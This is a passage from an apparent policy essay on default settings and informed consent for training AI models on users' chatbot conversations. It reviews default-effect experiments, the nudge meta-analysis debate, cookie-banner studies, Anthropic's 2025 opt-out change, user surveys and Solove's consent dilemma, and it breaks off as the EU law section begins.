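Researchers usually explain default effects by the effort of switching, the impression that the default is recommended, and people's tendency to judge other options against it. Effort includes the physical work of changing an option, such as finding a form or a stamp, and the mental work of deciding what one wants. Johnson and Goldstein (2004), in *Defaults and Donation Decisions*, add that many people would rather avoid decisions that are unpleasant to think about. Opting out of training takes only a few clicks, but a user has to know that the switch exists, find it and, probably hardest of all, form a view on what a company might do with her chats.

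People may also treat the default as advice. A new employee can reasonably assume that her firm's pension default suits most of the staff. That assumption is less safe when whoever sets the default also benefits from it, as an AI company does when it trains on its users' chats.

The remaining explanation is that people judge a change against their current situation and tend to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. A registered organ donor who considers leaving the register would lose the satisfaction of helping others, while someone who considers joining it may dwell on her body no longer being intact. A training setting could work the same way. Turning it off means no longer helping to "improve the model for everyone", in the words of OpenAI's label, while turning it on means handing over private conversations.

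Dinner, Johnson and colleagues (2010), in *Partitioning Default Effects*, tried to measure how much each explanation contributes. They asked adults in an online panel to imagine that a contractor had renovated their home and installed either cheap, inefficient incandescent light bulbs or expensive, efficient fluorescent ones. The contractor offered to swap the bulbs for free. When incandescent bulbs were already installed, 43.8 percent of participants chose them, compared with 20.2 percent when fluorescent bulbs were installed.

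Before choosing, participants listed their thoughts about the decision and marked each one as for or against one of the bulbs. Afterwards they rated how far they had chosen an option because it was easier, because the contractor seemed to want it, or because of what most people would do. None of these ratings predicted who kept the default, but the lists of thoughts did. The researchers scored the order of each list as follows:

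order = 2 × (median position of thoughts against the default − median position of thoughts for it) / number of thoughts

If someone lists two points in favour of the installed bulb and then two against it, the median positions are 1.5 and 3.5, and the score is 2 × (3.5 − 1.5) / 4 = 1, the maximum. Participants tended to start with the advantages of the installed bulb. Those who started with the case for fluorescent bulbs chose incandescent ones only 9.3 percent of the time, compared with 59.5 percent for everyone else. The team also found that changing the order in which people listed their thoughts could weaken the default effect.

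This is good evidence that a default can change what people think about as well as whether they bother to act. It is weaker evidence against the other two explanations, because switching took little effort when the swap was free and the contractor would do the work, and because people may not notice or admit that they took the easy option.

All three explanations also apply only to people who have seen the question, as everyone in an experiment has. A chatbot user who has never opened the settings page keeps the default without considering it. Laboratory figures may therefore understate how many people would keep the default when the switch is inside a menu.

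### Organ donors, pension savers and drivers

In an experiment first published in 2003, Johnson and Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state and had to decide whether to be organ donors. For one group the default was not to be a donor (opt-in), for another it was to be one (opt-out), and a third group had to choose with no default. Participants could change the default with a mouse click. Under opt-in, 42 percent agreed to be donors, compared with 82 percent under opt-out and 79 percent with no default.

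The same researchers found a larger gap between European countries. Every opt-out country counted a larger share of its people as donors than any opt-in country did, and nearly 60 percentage points separated the two groups. The Netherlands, then an opt-in country, had sent more than 12 million letters asking people to register, in a population of 15.8 million, without changing the rate. But opt-out countries count anyone who has not objected as a donor, including people who have never heard of the register.

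The difference in actual donations was much smaller. After adjusting for factors such as religion, education and transplant facilities, Johnson and Goldstein estimated 16.4 donors per million people under opt-out and 14.1 under opt-in. Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum (2020) reviewed the later evidence in *Does changing defaults save lives?* and also found higher rates of consent, donation and transplantation under opt-out, but they describe the default as one factor among many. The gap is smaller partly because families often have a say before doctors act on the register, whereas nobody makes a similar check with chatbot users before a training run.

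Defaults also affect decisions about large sums of money. Many employers in the United States offer a 401(k), a retirement account that employees fund from their pre-tax salary and employers often add to. In 2001, the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea published a study of a firm that had begun enrolling new employees automatically at 3 percent of pay unless they declined. Participation reached 86 percent. Later accounts differ on the participation rate without automatic enrolment. Johnson and Goldstein give 31 percent, while *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) gives 50. Even the smaller gap, 36 points, is large for what may be the most important financial decision an employee makes.

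The 3 percent default also reduced the number of people who chose to save more than 3 percent. Some employees who would have picked a higher rate on their own apparently settled for the default. This suggests that defaults also affect people who care about the outcome.

New Jersey and Pennsylvania both offered drivers a cheaper car insurance policy with a limited right to sue and a more expensive one with a full right. In Pennsylvania, where the full right was the default, at least 70 percent of drivers kept it. In New Jersey, where the limited right was the default, about one in five paid for the full right. Drivers in the two states may have differed in other ways, but in a questionnaire that randomly assigned people one default or the other, 53 percent chose the full right when it was preselected and 23 percent when it was not.

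### Counting the default-followers

These results can be turned into an estimate of how many people follow a default. Suppose that a share Y of the population would say yes whichever option was preselected, and a share N would say no either way. The rest, a share F, are default-followers, who end up with whatever was preselected. Then:

- participation under opt-in = Y
- participation under opt-out = Y + F
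- F = participation under opt-out − participation under opt-in

In the organ donation experiment, 42 percent of people would donate under either default, 40 percent (82 − 42) would follow whichever default they were given, and 18 percent would refuse under either. So about half of the 82 percent who counted as donors under opt-out counted only because of the default.

Default-followers are not necessarily indifferent, and the group with no default helps to show which way they lean. In that group everyone had to answer, and 79 percent said yes. If 42 of those 79 were people who would always say yes, the other 37 must have been default-followers. So 37 of the 40 default-followers, or 93 percent, said yes when they had to choose. As a general formula:

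share of default-followers who lean yes = (active choice − opt-in) / (opt-out − opt-in)

On these figures, an opt-out rule recorded most default-followers as they would have answered, while an opt-in rule recorded most of them wrongly.

But the experiment was small. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 54 people, and the margin of error on the 40 points is about 17 points either way. *Defaults versus framing* (Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 1,920 Americans, using methods publicly fixed in advance. In the replication, 62.5 percent agreed under opt-in, 73.5 percent under opt-out and 69.7 percent with no default. F falls to 11 points, and about two-thirds of the default-followers lean yes (7.2 / 11). This estimate of F is much more precise, so 11 points is a better guide than 40 to how people answer this question on a screen today.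 The two-thirds is rough, because the gap between the opt-out and no-default groups is small enough to be chance.

The calculation assumes that the groups are alike, which random assignment ensures but a comparison between countries does not. It also assumes that nobody reacts against the default. If 5 in every 100 people always rejected whatever was preselected, they would participate under opt-in and refuse under opt-out, so a measured gap of 40 points would mean that 45 in every 100 were following the default. Finally, it assumes that if nothing were preselected, people who say yes under opt-in would still say yes and people who refuse under opt-out would still refuse.

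The calculation also treats an answer on the neutral screen as a preference, which is its most doubtful step. Johnson and Goldstein argue that many people have no settled view on organ donation and form one only when asked. When Virginia required residents to choose, more than 24 percent refused to state a preference. The neutral figure therefore shows how people answer when they have to, and some of them may answer differently a week later. It is still better evidence of what they want than a default they left unchanged.

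### The average effect and the dispute over nudges

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results from studies that compared an opt-out group with an opt-in group, covering 73,675 people. On average, the groups differed by about two-thirds of a standard deviation (d = 0.68), the usual measure of how spread out people's answers are. For yes-or-no decisions, the gap averaged 27 percentage points. This is an average value of F, because the researchers defined the effect as the difference between opt-out and opt-in.

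The individual results varied widely. Of the 58 results, 46 showed a clear effect in the expected direction, ten showed no clear effect and two showed a clear effect in the opposite direction. Defaults had stronger effects on consumer decisions than on environmental ones, and when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo. According to *The Limits of Defaults*, more recent research has found smaller and less consistent effects.

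An average like this can be too high if researchers publish their successes but not their failures. Jachimowicz and colleagues looked for signs of this and found that, if anything, studies with larger effects were missing. They advise caution about that result because one of their tests is unreliable when studies differ as much as these do. Eric Johnson co-authored the meta-analysis, the organ donation experiment and the light-bulb study, which makes the replication by a separate team more valuable.

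Publication bias is at the centre of a wider dispute over nudges, which change how a choice is presented but leave every option open. Defaults are one kind of nudge. In 2022 Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and reported an average of d = 0.43. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data by averaging over several models of which results go unpublished, and the average fell to d = 0.04.

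Maier and colleagues' result for defaults is less clear than their title suggests. Mertens and colleagues had grouped defaults with other changes to the structure of a decision, such as making an option easier to choose. In Maier and colleagues' analysis, the average effect for this group fell from 0.58 to 0.12, and the data fitted "no effect" and "some effect" about equally well. When they used only the most precise estimate from each study, the average was 0.23 and the data fitted "some effect" about three times better. The group is too broad to show how well defaults work by themselves.

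Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, likewise found averages near zero after correcting for bias. They nevertheless named defaults as an exception, citing the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues. (One of the authors is Daniel Goldstein, who ran the organ donation experiment with Johnson.)

Other critics think an average over such different interventions means very little. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, point out that the largest food effect in the data came from a cafeteria that served bigger portions of pasta, after which people ate more pasta. They also suggest that publication bias could work in the opposite direction for defaults, because researchers may not bother to test an effect that everyone already expects. In *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), Replication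 Index objects that the bias-correcting models assume true effects form a symmetrical bell curve, so an average near zero implies many harmful nudges that nobody published. The data fit equally well if most nudges do almost nothing, a few do a lot and very few backfire. For defaults that seems more plausible, given that only two of the 58 results ran clearly in the wrong direction.

However, a pooled analysis of 14 meta-analyses covering more than 1,600 studies, summarised by Stehlík (2025) in *Signal vs. Noise*, again found that the average effect of nudges was indistinguishable from zero after correction for bias. The researchers found no reliable way to predict where nudges work, in part because most of the meta-analyses were of low quality. A single meta-analysis is therefore weak grounds for treating defaults as a proven exception. The replication by Chandrashekar and colleagues is better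 support, because they committed to the test before they knew the result. Default effects seem to be real, but the 27-point average may well be too high for a simple question on a screen, and it could be too low for a setting that people never see.

### What people do with privacy settings

Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (2002), in *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, ran two experiments on a question much closer to the training setting. They asked members of an online panel who had just completed a health survey whether the researchers could contact them about more surveys. When the sentence beside an empty box was "Notify me about more health surveys", 48.2 percent agreed, compared with 96.3 percent when it was "Do NOT notify me about more health surveys". The only difference was the sentence, which determined whether leaving the box empty counted as agreeing.

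The researchers also tested boxes that were already ticked. About 70 percent of people then took part with either sentence, even though the default was to take part in one case and not to take part in the other. The researchers suggest that a tick alerts some people that they are making a decision. If so, a default is strongest when nothing on the screen draws attention to it, and a switch inside a settings menu attracts even less notice than an empty box.

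The second experiment used yes and no buttons and included versions with no default. The table applies the calculation from the organ donation experiment to these results and to those of the matching replication. All figures are percentages except F, which is in percentage points.

| Question | Opt-in | No default | Opt-out | F | Default-followers who lean yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organ donation, Johnson and Goldstein | 42 | 79 | 82 | 40 | 93 |
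| Organ donation, Chandrashekar and colleagues | 62.5 | 69.7 | 73.5 | 11 | 65 |
| "Notify me", Johnson and colleagues | 59.9 | 88.5 | 89.2 | 29 | 98 |
| "Do NOT notify me", Johnson and colleagues | 44.2 | 70.8 | 76.9 | 33 | 81 |
| "Notify me", Chandrashekar and colleagues | 88.6 | 93.4 | 93.1 | 4.5 | About 100 |

Johnson and colleagues tested only about 40 people on each version, all of whom had just volunteered for a survey. The researchers warn that such participants were well disposed to being contacted again. The people who followed the default leaned towards yes because most of them liked the request.

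In the replication, the default made little difference to how people answered the "Notify me" question. Chandrashekar and colleagues recruited participants on a platform that pays people to complete surveys. Nearly all of them presumably already wanted to hear about more surveys, so few would have followed the default.

Wording mattered far more than the default. Across all the defaults, 91.7 percent agreed when the sentence was "Notify me" and only 28.9 percent when it was "Do NOT notify me". For the negative sentence, participation was 33.6 percent under opt-in and 27.6 percent under opt-out, which would make F negative. F cannot be negative, so at least one of the assumptions failed. Many people probably misread a question in which they had to answer "no" to agree to be notified.

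The effect of wording was also hard to predict. In another test, about receiving information on organ donation, the negative sentence increased consent instead of reducing it. That test also showed a default effect, with 50.2 percent agreeing under opt-out and 37.3 percent under opt-in, although the abstract reports that it found none. Comparisons of training settings should therefore cover the label as well as the default. The label on Claude's switch, "Help Improve our AI models", describes the same choice as "Let us train on your conversations" but may lead people to answer differently.

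Real privacy settings show very low rates of opting out. In 2010 the American advertising industry introduced AdChoices, an icon on online ads that links to a website where people can opt out of ads based on their browsing. Johnson, Shriver and Du (2020), in *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising*, examined transactions on an exchange where companies buy and sell advertising space, and found that only 0.23 percent of American ad impressions (single showings of an ad) went to users who had opted out. This is a share of ads, not people, so the share of people who opted out could be somewhat different, but their browsing habits would have to differ greatly from other users' for it to reach even 5 percent.

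An ad shown to an opted-out user earned 52 percent less than a comparable ad, and the researchers estimated that the industry lost about $8.58 for each American who opted out. People who opted out also tended to be more technologically sophisticated. Johnson, Bellman and Lohse had found no sign that experienced internet users were less affected by defaults, but their participants were all shown the question and did not have to look for it. Experience may therefore help people find a setting more than it helps them resist a default.

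The 0.23 percent figure is an estimate of N, the people who refuse even when refusing takes effort. Everyone else is in Y or F, and we can't tell from this figure how many are in each, so it doesn't show that almost everyone is content with targeted ads.

Apple's tracking prompt gives a rough idea of how people answer when asked. Since 2021 Apple has required iPhone apps to get permission before tracking a person across other companies' apps and websites. The prompt has one button to allow tracking and another to refuse it, and neither is preselected. Mobile analytics firms' estimates of the consent rate have ranged from roughly a quarter to a half. The estimates vary partly because some people set their phones to block all such requests and never see the prompt. A firm can count them as refusals or leave them out.

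The two sets of figures suggest that at least half of the people counted as accepting tracking under an opt-out rule would refuse if asked. The comparison is loose, because the questions differ and the word "track" on Apple's prompt invites refusal. But a gap of 50 points or more is hard to explain by wording alone. If most people who keep the default would rather refuse, tracking is the reverse of organ donation, where an opt-out rule matched what most such people said when asked.

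### The missing figure for AI training

No AI company appears to have published the share of its users who turn training off, or the share who turn it on where the default is off. Estimates from other contexts are a poor substitute because they vary so widely. The default's effect was 4.5 percentage points for paid survey-takers deciding about more surveys and at least 36 points for new employees deciding about a pension. The effect for a chatbot's training setting could fall anywhere in that range or above it.

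An opt-out rate alone would not answer the main question either. If a company announced that 90 percent of its users had left training on, Y + F in the calculation above would be 90 percent. Perhaps 80 percent would have turned the setting on themselves had it been off, and 10 percent were following the default, or the figures were 10 and 80. GitHub's thanks to users who "choose to help" would be fair to most of them in the first case and to few in the second.

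AI users could plausibly lean either way on sharing their chats for training. Someone who likes a free chatbot may be glad to help improve it, much as the volunteers in 2002 were happy to hear about more surveys. But a user gains almost nothing from the use of her own chats, and they may be far more personal than a browsing history. The next section covers surveys of what people say they want, which can narrow this down but cannot show what they would do.

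Telling users that a default is meant to influence them may not help much either. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review article, reports that disclosing a nudge does not change how strongly people respond to it, but whether they already wanted the option does. On that evidence, a default should have less power over people who have thought about training and dislike it than over people like the accountant, who has never opened the settings page.

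The companies could measure all this cheaply by showing new users one of three sign-up screens at random, with training on, training off or nothing preselected, and comparing their choices. With 10,000 people for each screen, the margin of error on F would be less than 1.5 percentage points. The companies could not later prompt the opt-in group to switch training on, because such prompts can weaken the effect of a protective default.

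Anthropic knows how many existing Claude users turned training off on its mandatory screen in 2025. People shown that screen at least saw the question, so comparing their choices with those of users who had to find the switch in a menu would give some idea of how much seeing it matters.

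## What users read, see and understand before the setting takes effect

An unchanged setting counts as informed consent only if the user knows she has a choice, understands roughly what it involves, and can refuse without undue burden, such as lost time, money or features. Researchers have tested all these conditions, sometimes on chatbots but more often on websites, which relied on notice and consent long before chatbots did.

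### Who knows about the setting

*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a June and July 2024 survey of 906 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least once a week. Of these, 53.8 percent did not know that companies could train on what they typed, and another 10.5 percent believed that companies did not. Only 14.1 percent knew that they could opt out, so at least three in five of the 35.8 percent who knew about training did not know they could opt out.

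Grosse is an independent researcher and Ebert works at a Swiss university, so neither had an obvious commercial stake in the result. But two-thirds of the people they surveyed used chatbots at work, and some of them presumably had business accounts whose conversations aren't used for training. Not knowing about the setting does those people no harm, but it matters more for someone like the accountant, who does a client's work on a personal account.

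A survey from June 2026 suggests that more people may know about training now. According to DuckDuckGo's *56% of AI enthusiasts (and a third of all users) tell chatbots*, 53 percent of 1,944 American adults did not know, or were not sure, that most chatbots train on conversations by default, which leaves 47 percent who did know. The surveys covered different countries and asked different questions, and the American one included people who don't use chatbots, so the difference may not be a real trend. DuckDuckGo paid for the survey and ran it, and it benefits from showing that people are badly informed about the big chatbots because it promotes its own chat service as a private alternative to them.

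Surveys also cannot show whether people who know about training look for the switch. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) describes a laboratory study in which ten people completed tasks with ChatGPT. When they used the ordinary interface, nobody looked for the training or memory controls, although both were available from the profile icon. When the researchers added a panel that displayed both controls, eight explored them and five used at least one.

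Ten people are too few to estimate a rate, and some may have used the controls because they thought the researchers wanted them to. Still, none of them looked for the setting unprompted, even though the study was about privacy. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), seven participants said a similar panel had made them think more about privacy or become more careful. One of them had not realised "how much data I was feeding the chatbots".

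### What people learn from privacy policies

Companies disclose training in their privacy policies and help pages, so users could learn about it by reading them. In 2008, McDonald and Cranor, in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, estimated how long that would take if people did it for every website they visited. They counted the words in the policies of 75 popular sites and found a median of 2,514, which takes about ten minutes at 250 words a minute. From data on browsing habits, they estimated that the average American internet user visited 1,462 different sites a year. That gives:

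1,462 policies × 10 minutes ≈ 244 hours a year

McDonald and Cranor estimated that an American internet user would need about 40 minutes a day to read, once a year, the privacy policy of every site they visit. The estimate ranged from 181 to 304 hours a year, depending on assumptions about the length of policies and the number of sites. They valued the time at $781 billion a year nationally, when the American online advertising market was worth about $21 billion.

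The number of sites is the least certain part of the calculation, because the researchers had to extrapolate it from weekly and monthly figures. It also matters less for chatbots, since most people use only a few. In another test, McDonald and Cranor asked people to find a simple fact in a single policy, which took about six minutes. The accountant could spare six minutes to find out whether OpenAI trains on her chats, but she would first have to suspect that there was something to look up. She might also need longer, because King and colleagues found that companies often put such details in other documents.

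Few people read even one policy. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Students could skip the privacy policy with a "quick join" button, and 74 percent did. The rest spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that takes about half an hour to read. Everyone then had to go through the terms of service, spending an average of 51 seconds instead of the 15 to 17 minutes needed. The terms included clauses that let NameDrop share data with employers and the US National Security Agency, and required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. About 98 percent of the students missed these clauses, and 93 percent agreed to the terms.

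Older people did little better. In *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (2022), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch repeated the experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 and over. Of these, 77.6 percent agreed to the privacy policy without opening it, and 83.4 percent accepted terms that required them to give up a kidney or another "redundant organ". Yet in an earlier survey, 65 percent of Americans over 50 said that they read privacy policies.

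These experiments probably make people look somewhat more careless than they are. The researchers told the older participants that they were evaluating a site before its launch and could delete their accounts afterwards, so they had little reason to worry about the terms. But Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch also cite a study of real software companies' websites, where fewer than 0.2 percent of more than 48,000 visitors opened the terms of service.

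People pay some attention to short texts that they don't have to open. In another experiment that Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch describe, nearly 80 percent of people who saw a checkbox and a link to a policy ticked the box without opening the policy. Those who saw the 451-word policy itself spent almost a minute on it, about half the time needed to read it all. A sentence about training beside the sign-up button would therefore probably reach many more people than a paragraph in the privacy policy.

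### Understanding what the switch does

A user who has found the switch still has to work out what it does for her. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, studied 354 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support at least once a month. Each participant considered four of nine privacy controls, such as a training opt-out or a button to delete a conversation. For each control, they imagined a new chatbot that offered it, then rated how much it would change their willingness to use the chatbot and how protected they would feel.

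In a study by researchers mostly at Duke University, controls for deleting conversations or accounts had the largest positive effect. The training opt-out did worse, and participants had trouble understanding how it worked. The researchers had already excluded people who failed two or more checks on what the controls were, so participants could often recognise the definition of a training opt-out without knowing how it would affect them. Many also doubted that companies would honour such controls.

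A preference for deletion makes some sense, because a company still stores chats it isn't allowed to train on. But someone who mistakes the training switch for a general privacy switch may type things she would otherwise leave out.

The labels can add to the confusion. Ali, Arunasalam and Farrukh (2025), in *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms*, analysed about 2.5 million posts from the main ChatGPT forum on Reddit, written between December 2022 and July 2024. Some users complained that training was on by default and hard to turn off. One had trouble because OpenAI had renamed the control from "chat history and model training" to "improve the model for everyone", and online guides still used the old name. The new name omits the word "training" and describes a benefit few people would object to, so users have to infer that their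 conversations provide it.

Forum complaints show what can go wrong but not how often. Only 1.2 percent of the posts were about security or privacy.

### What cookie banners show about refusing

Turning off training is free at the main chatbot companies and takes a few clicks. On Reddit, some users complained that they also lost features when they opted out. Ali and colleagues report that many saw this as a deliberate attempt to push them into sharing. Researchers use the terms "deceptive design" and "dark patterns" for interfaces that steer people to a choice they would be less likely to make on a neutral screen.

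The best evidence on such designs comes from cookie banners, which ask visitors to let a website store small files that can track their browsing. Between November 2018 and March 2019, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, tested different banners on 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site. They did not ask visitors beforehand for permission to observe them, partly because they expected most people to ignore the request.

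In one experiment, each visitor saw one of nine banners at random. Two of the banners listed types of cookie, such as marketing and analytics, with a checkbox for each. These two were identical except that one had every box ticked in advance and the other had only the compulsory box ticked. The researchers also obtained data from Cookiebot, a company that supplies similar banners to about 2,000 websites. The table shows the percentage of people who accepted all the cookies, out of those who made a choice.

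| | Optional boxes empty | Optional boxes ticked in advance |
|---|---|---|
| German shopping site, Utz and colleagues | 0.16 | 83.55 |
| Cookiebot's customers | 5.59 | 98.84 |

This gap is much larger than any in the previous section's experiments. It shrinks if we also count the visitors who ignored the banner, as most did. Counted that way, a little over a quarter of the people who saw the ticked boxes accepted everything, compared with fewer than 0.1 percent of those who saw the empty ones.

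Neither version shows how many visitors were willing to accept cookies. With the boxes empty, a visitor who didn't mind cookies had to tick several boxes to say so, and hardly anyone would bother. When the banner had two equally prominent buttons, "Accept" and "Decline", more people accepted than declined. Even those choices are hard to interpret, because some people thought that refusing would limit their use of the site. In a follow-up survey, 94 people explained what they expected to happen if they clicked "Decline". Of these, 28 thought they would lose access to the site, 17 thought that parts of it would stop working, and 12 thought the site would collect their data anyway. The respondents were a tiny, self-selected group, but their fears were reasonable, since some websites do shut out people who refuse.

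On banners with only an "Accept" button, highlighting the button raised the share of phone users who clicked it from 39.2 to 50.8 percent.

Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, tested what happens when refusing takes an extra step. They first examined 680 popular UK websites that used common consent tools. Half had no button for rejecting all tracking, and only 11.8 percent met three basic conditions drawn from EU law, which the next section covers. The researchers then gave 40 people in the United States a browser extension that added consent pop-ups to the websites they visited in their daily lives. Each person answered eight pop-up designs four times and was told to follow their own preferences.

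Moving the "reject all" button from the first page of a consent pop-up to a later one raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points. The study had few participants, so the true effect for the pop-up that blocked the page could be from 15 to 29 points. About 93 percent of all interactions went no further than the first page. Acceptance fell by 8 to 20 points when the first page listed the purposes of the tracking or the companies involved.

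Blocking the page until people answered did not change how many accepted, but people ignored non-blocking pop-ups more than three times as often as blocking ones. A company can therefore force every user to answer and still steer the answers through the layout of the screen.

At the end, the researchers showed the participants their own answers, and 11 disagreed that these matched what they ideally wanted. The most common explanation was the design of the pop-ups. Most participants were young and educated, and the researchers recruited them mainly through a computer science department, so other people may be easier to steer.

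### Anthropic's change in 2025

When Anthropic switched from opt-in to opt-out, it asked its existing users directly, which makes the switch much easier to defend than a change buried in a privacy policy. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) compares the old and new privacy policies for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to companies' terms. Wheeler found that Anthropic had emailed users about the main changes, and that the new policy also added device location to the data Anthropic collects automatically.

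Anthropic showed existing users a pop-up in the app about its new terms. The pop-up had a large "Accept" button and, below it, a smaller switch that allowed training and was already on. Anyone who clicked "Accept" without touching the switch agreed to training as well as to the new terms. They also agreed to five-year retention instead of 30 days, because Anthropic tied retention to the same switch. New users choose their setting when they sign up.

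According to heise online's *Opt-out required* (2025), existing users had until 28 September to decide. Anthropic later moved the deadline to 8 October. Users could keep using Claude whichever option they chose.

Heise online also reports that Anthropic wants the longer storage because AI models take 18 to 24 months to develop and it needs consistent data over that time. This explains why 30 days would be inconvenient, but it is a better argument for two or three years than for five. A user who was happy to help train Claude but did not want her chats kept until 2030 could not choose a shorter period and would have had to delete them herself.

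Anthropic introduced the update as "giving users the choice" to allow training. Users already had that choice under the old policy, and the main change was to the default.

The banner experiments suggest that this screen produced more agreement than a neutral one would have. It combined a preselected option with a prominent button for accepting, and each of these raised acceptance on the German shopping site. It also used the same button for accepting the new terms and allowing training, so a person who only wanted to get past the terms allowed training with one click, whereas refusing it took two.

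The size of the effect is much harder to judge. People may care more about their conversations than about cookies from a shop they will never visit again. Refusing was also easier than on many cookie banners, because the switch was on the first screen. Nouwens and colleagues found their largest effect when the option to refuse was not on the first screen. On the shopping site's ticked banner, visitors had to untick several boxes to refuse everything, and 16 percent of those who made a choice still did. Claude users had to move only one switch, so it would be surprising if a smaller share refused, but an upper limit is much harder to set.

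Anthropic's handling of consent was good compared with the rest of the industry. Its best defence is that it asked every existing user who wanted to keep using Claude. Unlike GitHub, it did not treat silence as agreement. Users who ignored the pop-up were not allowing training, and they eventually had to answer it. They could refuse without losing any features and could change their minds later.

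Anthropic did well at telling people they had a choice and making it easy to refuse. It did worse at making sure that people who accepted meant to. Two buttons of the same size, "Allow training" and "Don't allow training", on a screen separate from the new terms would have taken users a few more seconds and left much less doubt about what they intended. Anthropic would probably have received fewer conversations, which may be why companies rarely ask this way.

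### What people say they want

Surveys suggest that many users are not happy for companies to train on their data, although the size of the majority depends on who asks and how. A poorly designed screen can therefore do harm by recording consent that these users would not otherwise have given.

In 2025 Meta began training AI on Europeans' personal data without first asking for their consent. The European privacy group noyb commissioned the Gallup Institute to survey 1,000 Meta users in Germany, and only 7 percent wanted Meta to use their personal data for AI training (*only 7% of users want Meta to use their personal data*, 2025).

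Noyb had sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter and was considering a class action at the time, so it had a strong interest in a low number. A polling firm carried out the survey, but noyb chose what to emphasise. "Wanting" is also a high bar, because someone who doesn't mind training may still not want it. The survey was about years of social media activity, and people may feel differently about their questions to a chatbot.

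Meta told users about the change, but in the survey only 40 percent of Instagram users remembered the in-app notification and only 39 percent of Facebook users remembered the email. Some people will have seen the message and forgotten it, but they can hardly have made a considered decision based on it. In total, 73 percent had heard about the plans somehow, which noyb credits to wide media coverage. A change at a smaller company would not get as much coverage.

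In DuckDuckGo's survey, 58 percent of American adults said they were uncomfortable with companies training AI on their conversations, and 30 percent were very uncomfortable. The other 42 percent included people who were comfortable and people with no strong view. This is consistent with noyb's result if a large group neither wants training nor strongly opposes it.

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) found that people considered their chatbot conversations more sensitive than their emails or social media posts, but less sensitive than their text messages and phone calls. On average, participants did not expect their chats to stay private, yet they were unwilling to let companies use the chats to improve their experience elsewhere online, especially on social media. Expecting little privacy is therefore not the same as giving permission.

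Survey answers do not reliably predict what people will do. A person who is uncomfortable with training may still accept it in exchange for a free chatbot. The surveys are good evidence that many people who leave the setting unchanged would rather not take part, but they do not show how many would refuse if they were asked on screen.

### Can individuals manage their own privacy?

The American law professor Daniel Solove argued in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2013 that better notices and consent screens cannot solve this problem. He calls the existing approach "privacy self-management" because it leaves people to decide who may use their data and for what. He thinks people cannot do this well, for two kinds of reasons.

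Two problems make it hard for users to give informed consent. The first is psychological. People do not read privacy policies, do not understand them when they do, and lack the background knowledge to judge the consequences. The second affects even well-informed and careful users, who deal with too many companies to assess each one. The harm often comes from combining pieces of information that seemed harmless when users shared them, and it may come years later, through a company they have never heard of. Users therefore have to weigh an immediate benefit against a risk that nobody could estimate for them.

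Part of this argument is weaker for chatbots than for websites, because someone who uses two chatbots has two training settings to manage rather than 1,462 privacy policies. The rest applies equally to chatbots. The accountant cannot estimate the chance that a model will memorise her client's loan, and neither can the company. She also doesn't know which later products the company will train on her chats, or whether it will change its terms, as Anthropic did. She would learn from a clear screen that she had a choice, but not much about what was at stake.

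Others reply that people who leave a setting alone may not mind it. Reading a long policy to avoid a small risk is a poor use of time, so a sensible person might skip it and accept the default. They argue that people already weigh the benefits of a service against the loss of privacy, and that their behaviour is better evidence of what they want than their complaints to pollsters. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch cite a meta-analysis that gives this some support. It found that people with stronger privacy concerns used online services less, shared less personal information and took more steps to protect themselves. If people who care about privacy tend to act on it, then people who do nothing may care less. Ali and colleagues also found many ChatGPT users who dismissed privacy worries or thought the benefits outweighed them.

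This reply is probably right about many users. Some have seen the switch, thought about it briefly and left it on because they like the product, and calling that a failure of consent would be condescending. The risk to any one person from having a chat used for training also appears low, so leaving the switch on is not obviously a bad choice.

But behaviour reveals a preference only if the person knew she could have acted differently. In the British survey, 86 percent of weekly chatbot users did not know they could opt out or were not sure, so their unchanged settings are almost no evidence of what they wanted. Ali and colleagues also describe users who had given up on controlling their data because they considered sharing it unavoidable. These people knew about training and did nothing, but they did not agree to it in any useful sense. Users' settings are therefore much better evidence of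 what they want when a company has asked them than when it has left the switch in a menu.

Solove calls this problem the "consent dilemma" because the obvious alternative, letting regulators decide which uses of data to allow, takes the decision away from people who would have happily made it themselves. So he does not conclude that the law should forbid everything that people fail to understand. If a regulator banned all training on consumer chats, it would protect the accountant's client, but it would also stop a novelist who enjoys using Claude and has read all the terms from donating her conversations to improve it.

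## What the law accepts as permission

Solove's dilemma is most acute where a company needs a person's consent to use her data, but the law often does not require consent. In the European Union, a company that wants to train on chats can ask users to agree, or it can rely on its own interest in improving the product and let them object. The consent rules prohibit a setting that is on by default, but the rules on a company's own interest are looser, so an opt-out default can be lawful. The United States has no general federal privacy law, and regulators there mostly act against companies that mislead people.

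### Consent in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied in the EU since May 2018. It protects personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. That generally excludes a client company's loan figures but includes the accountant's remark that the borrower is the director's brother. Anyone who handles personal data needs one of six legal grounds, such as consent.

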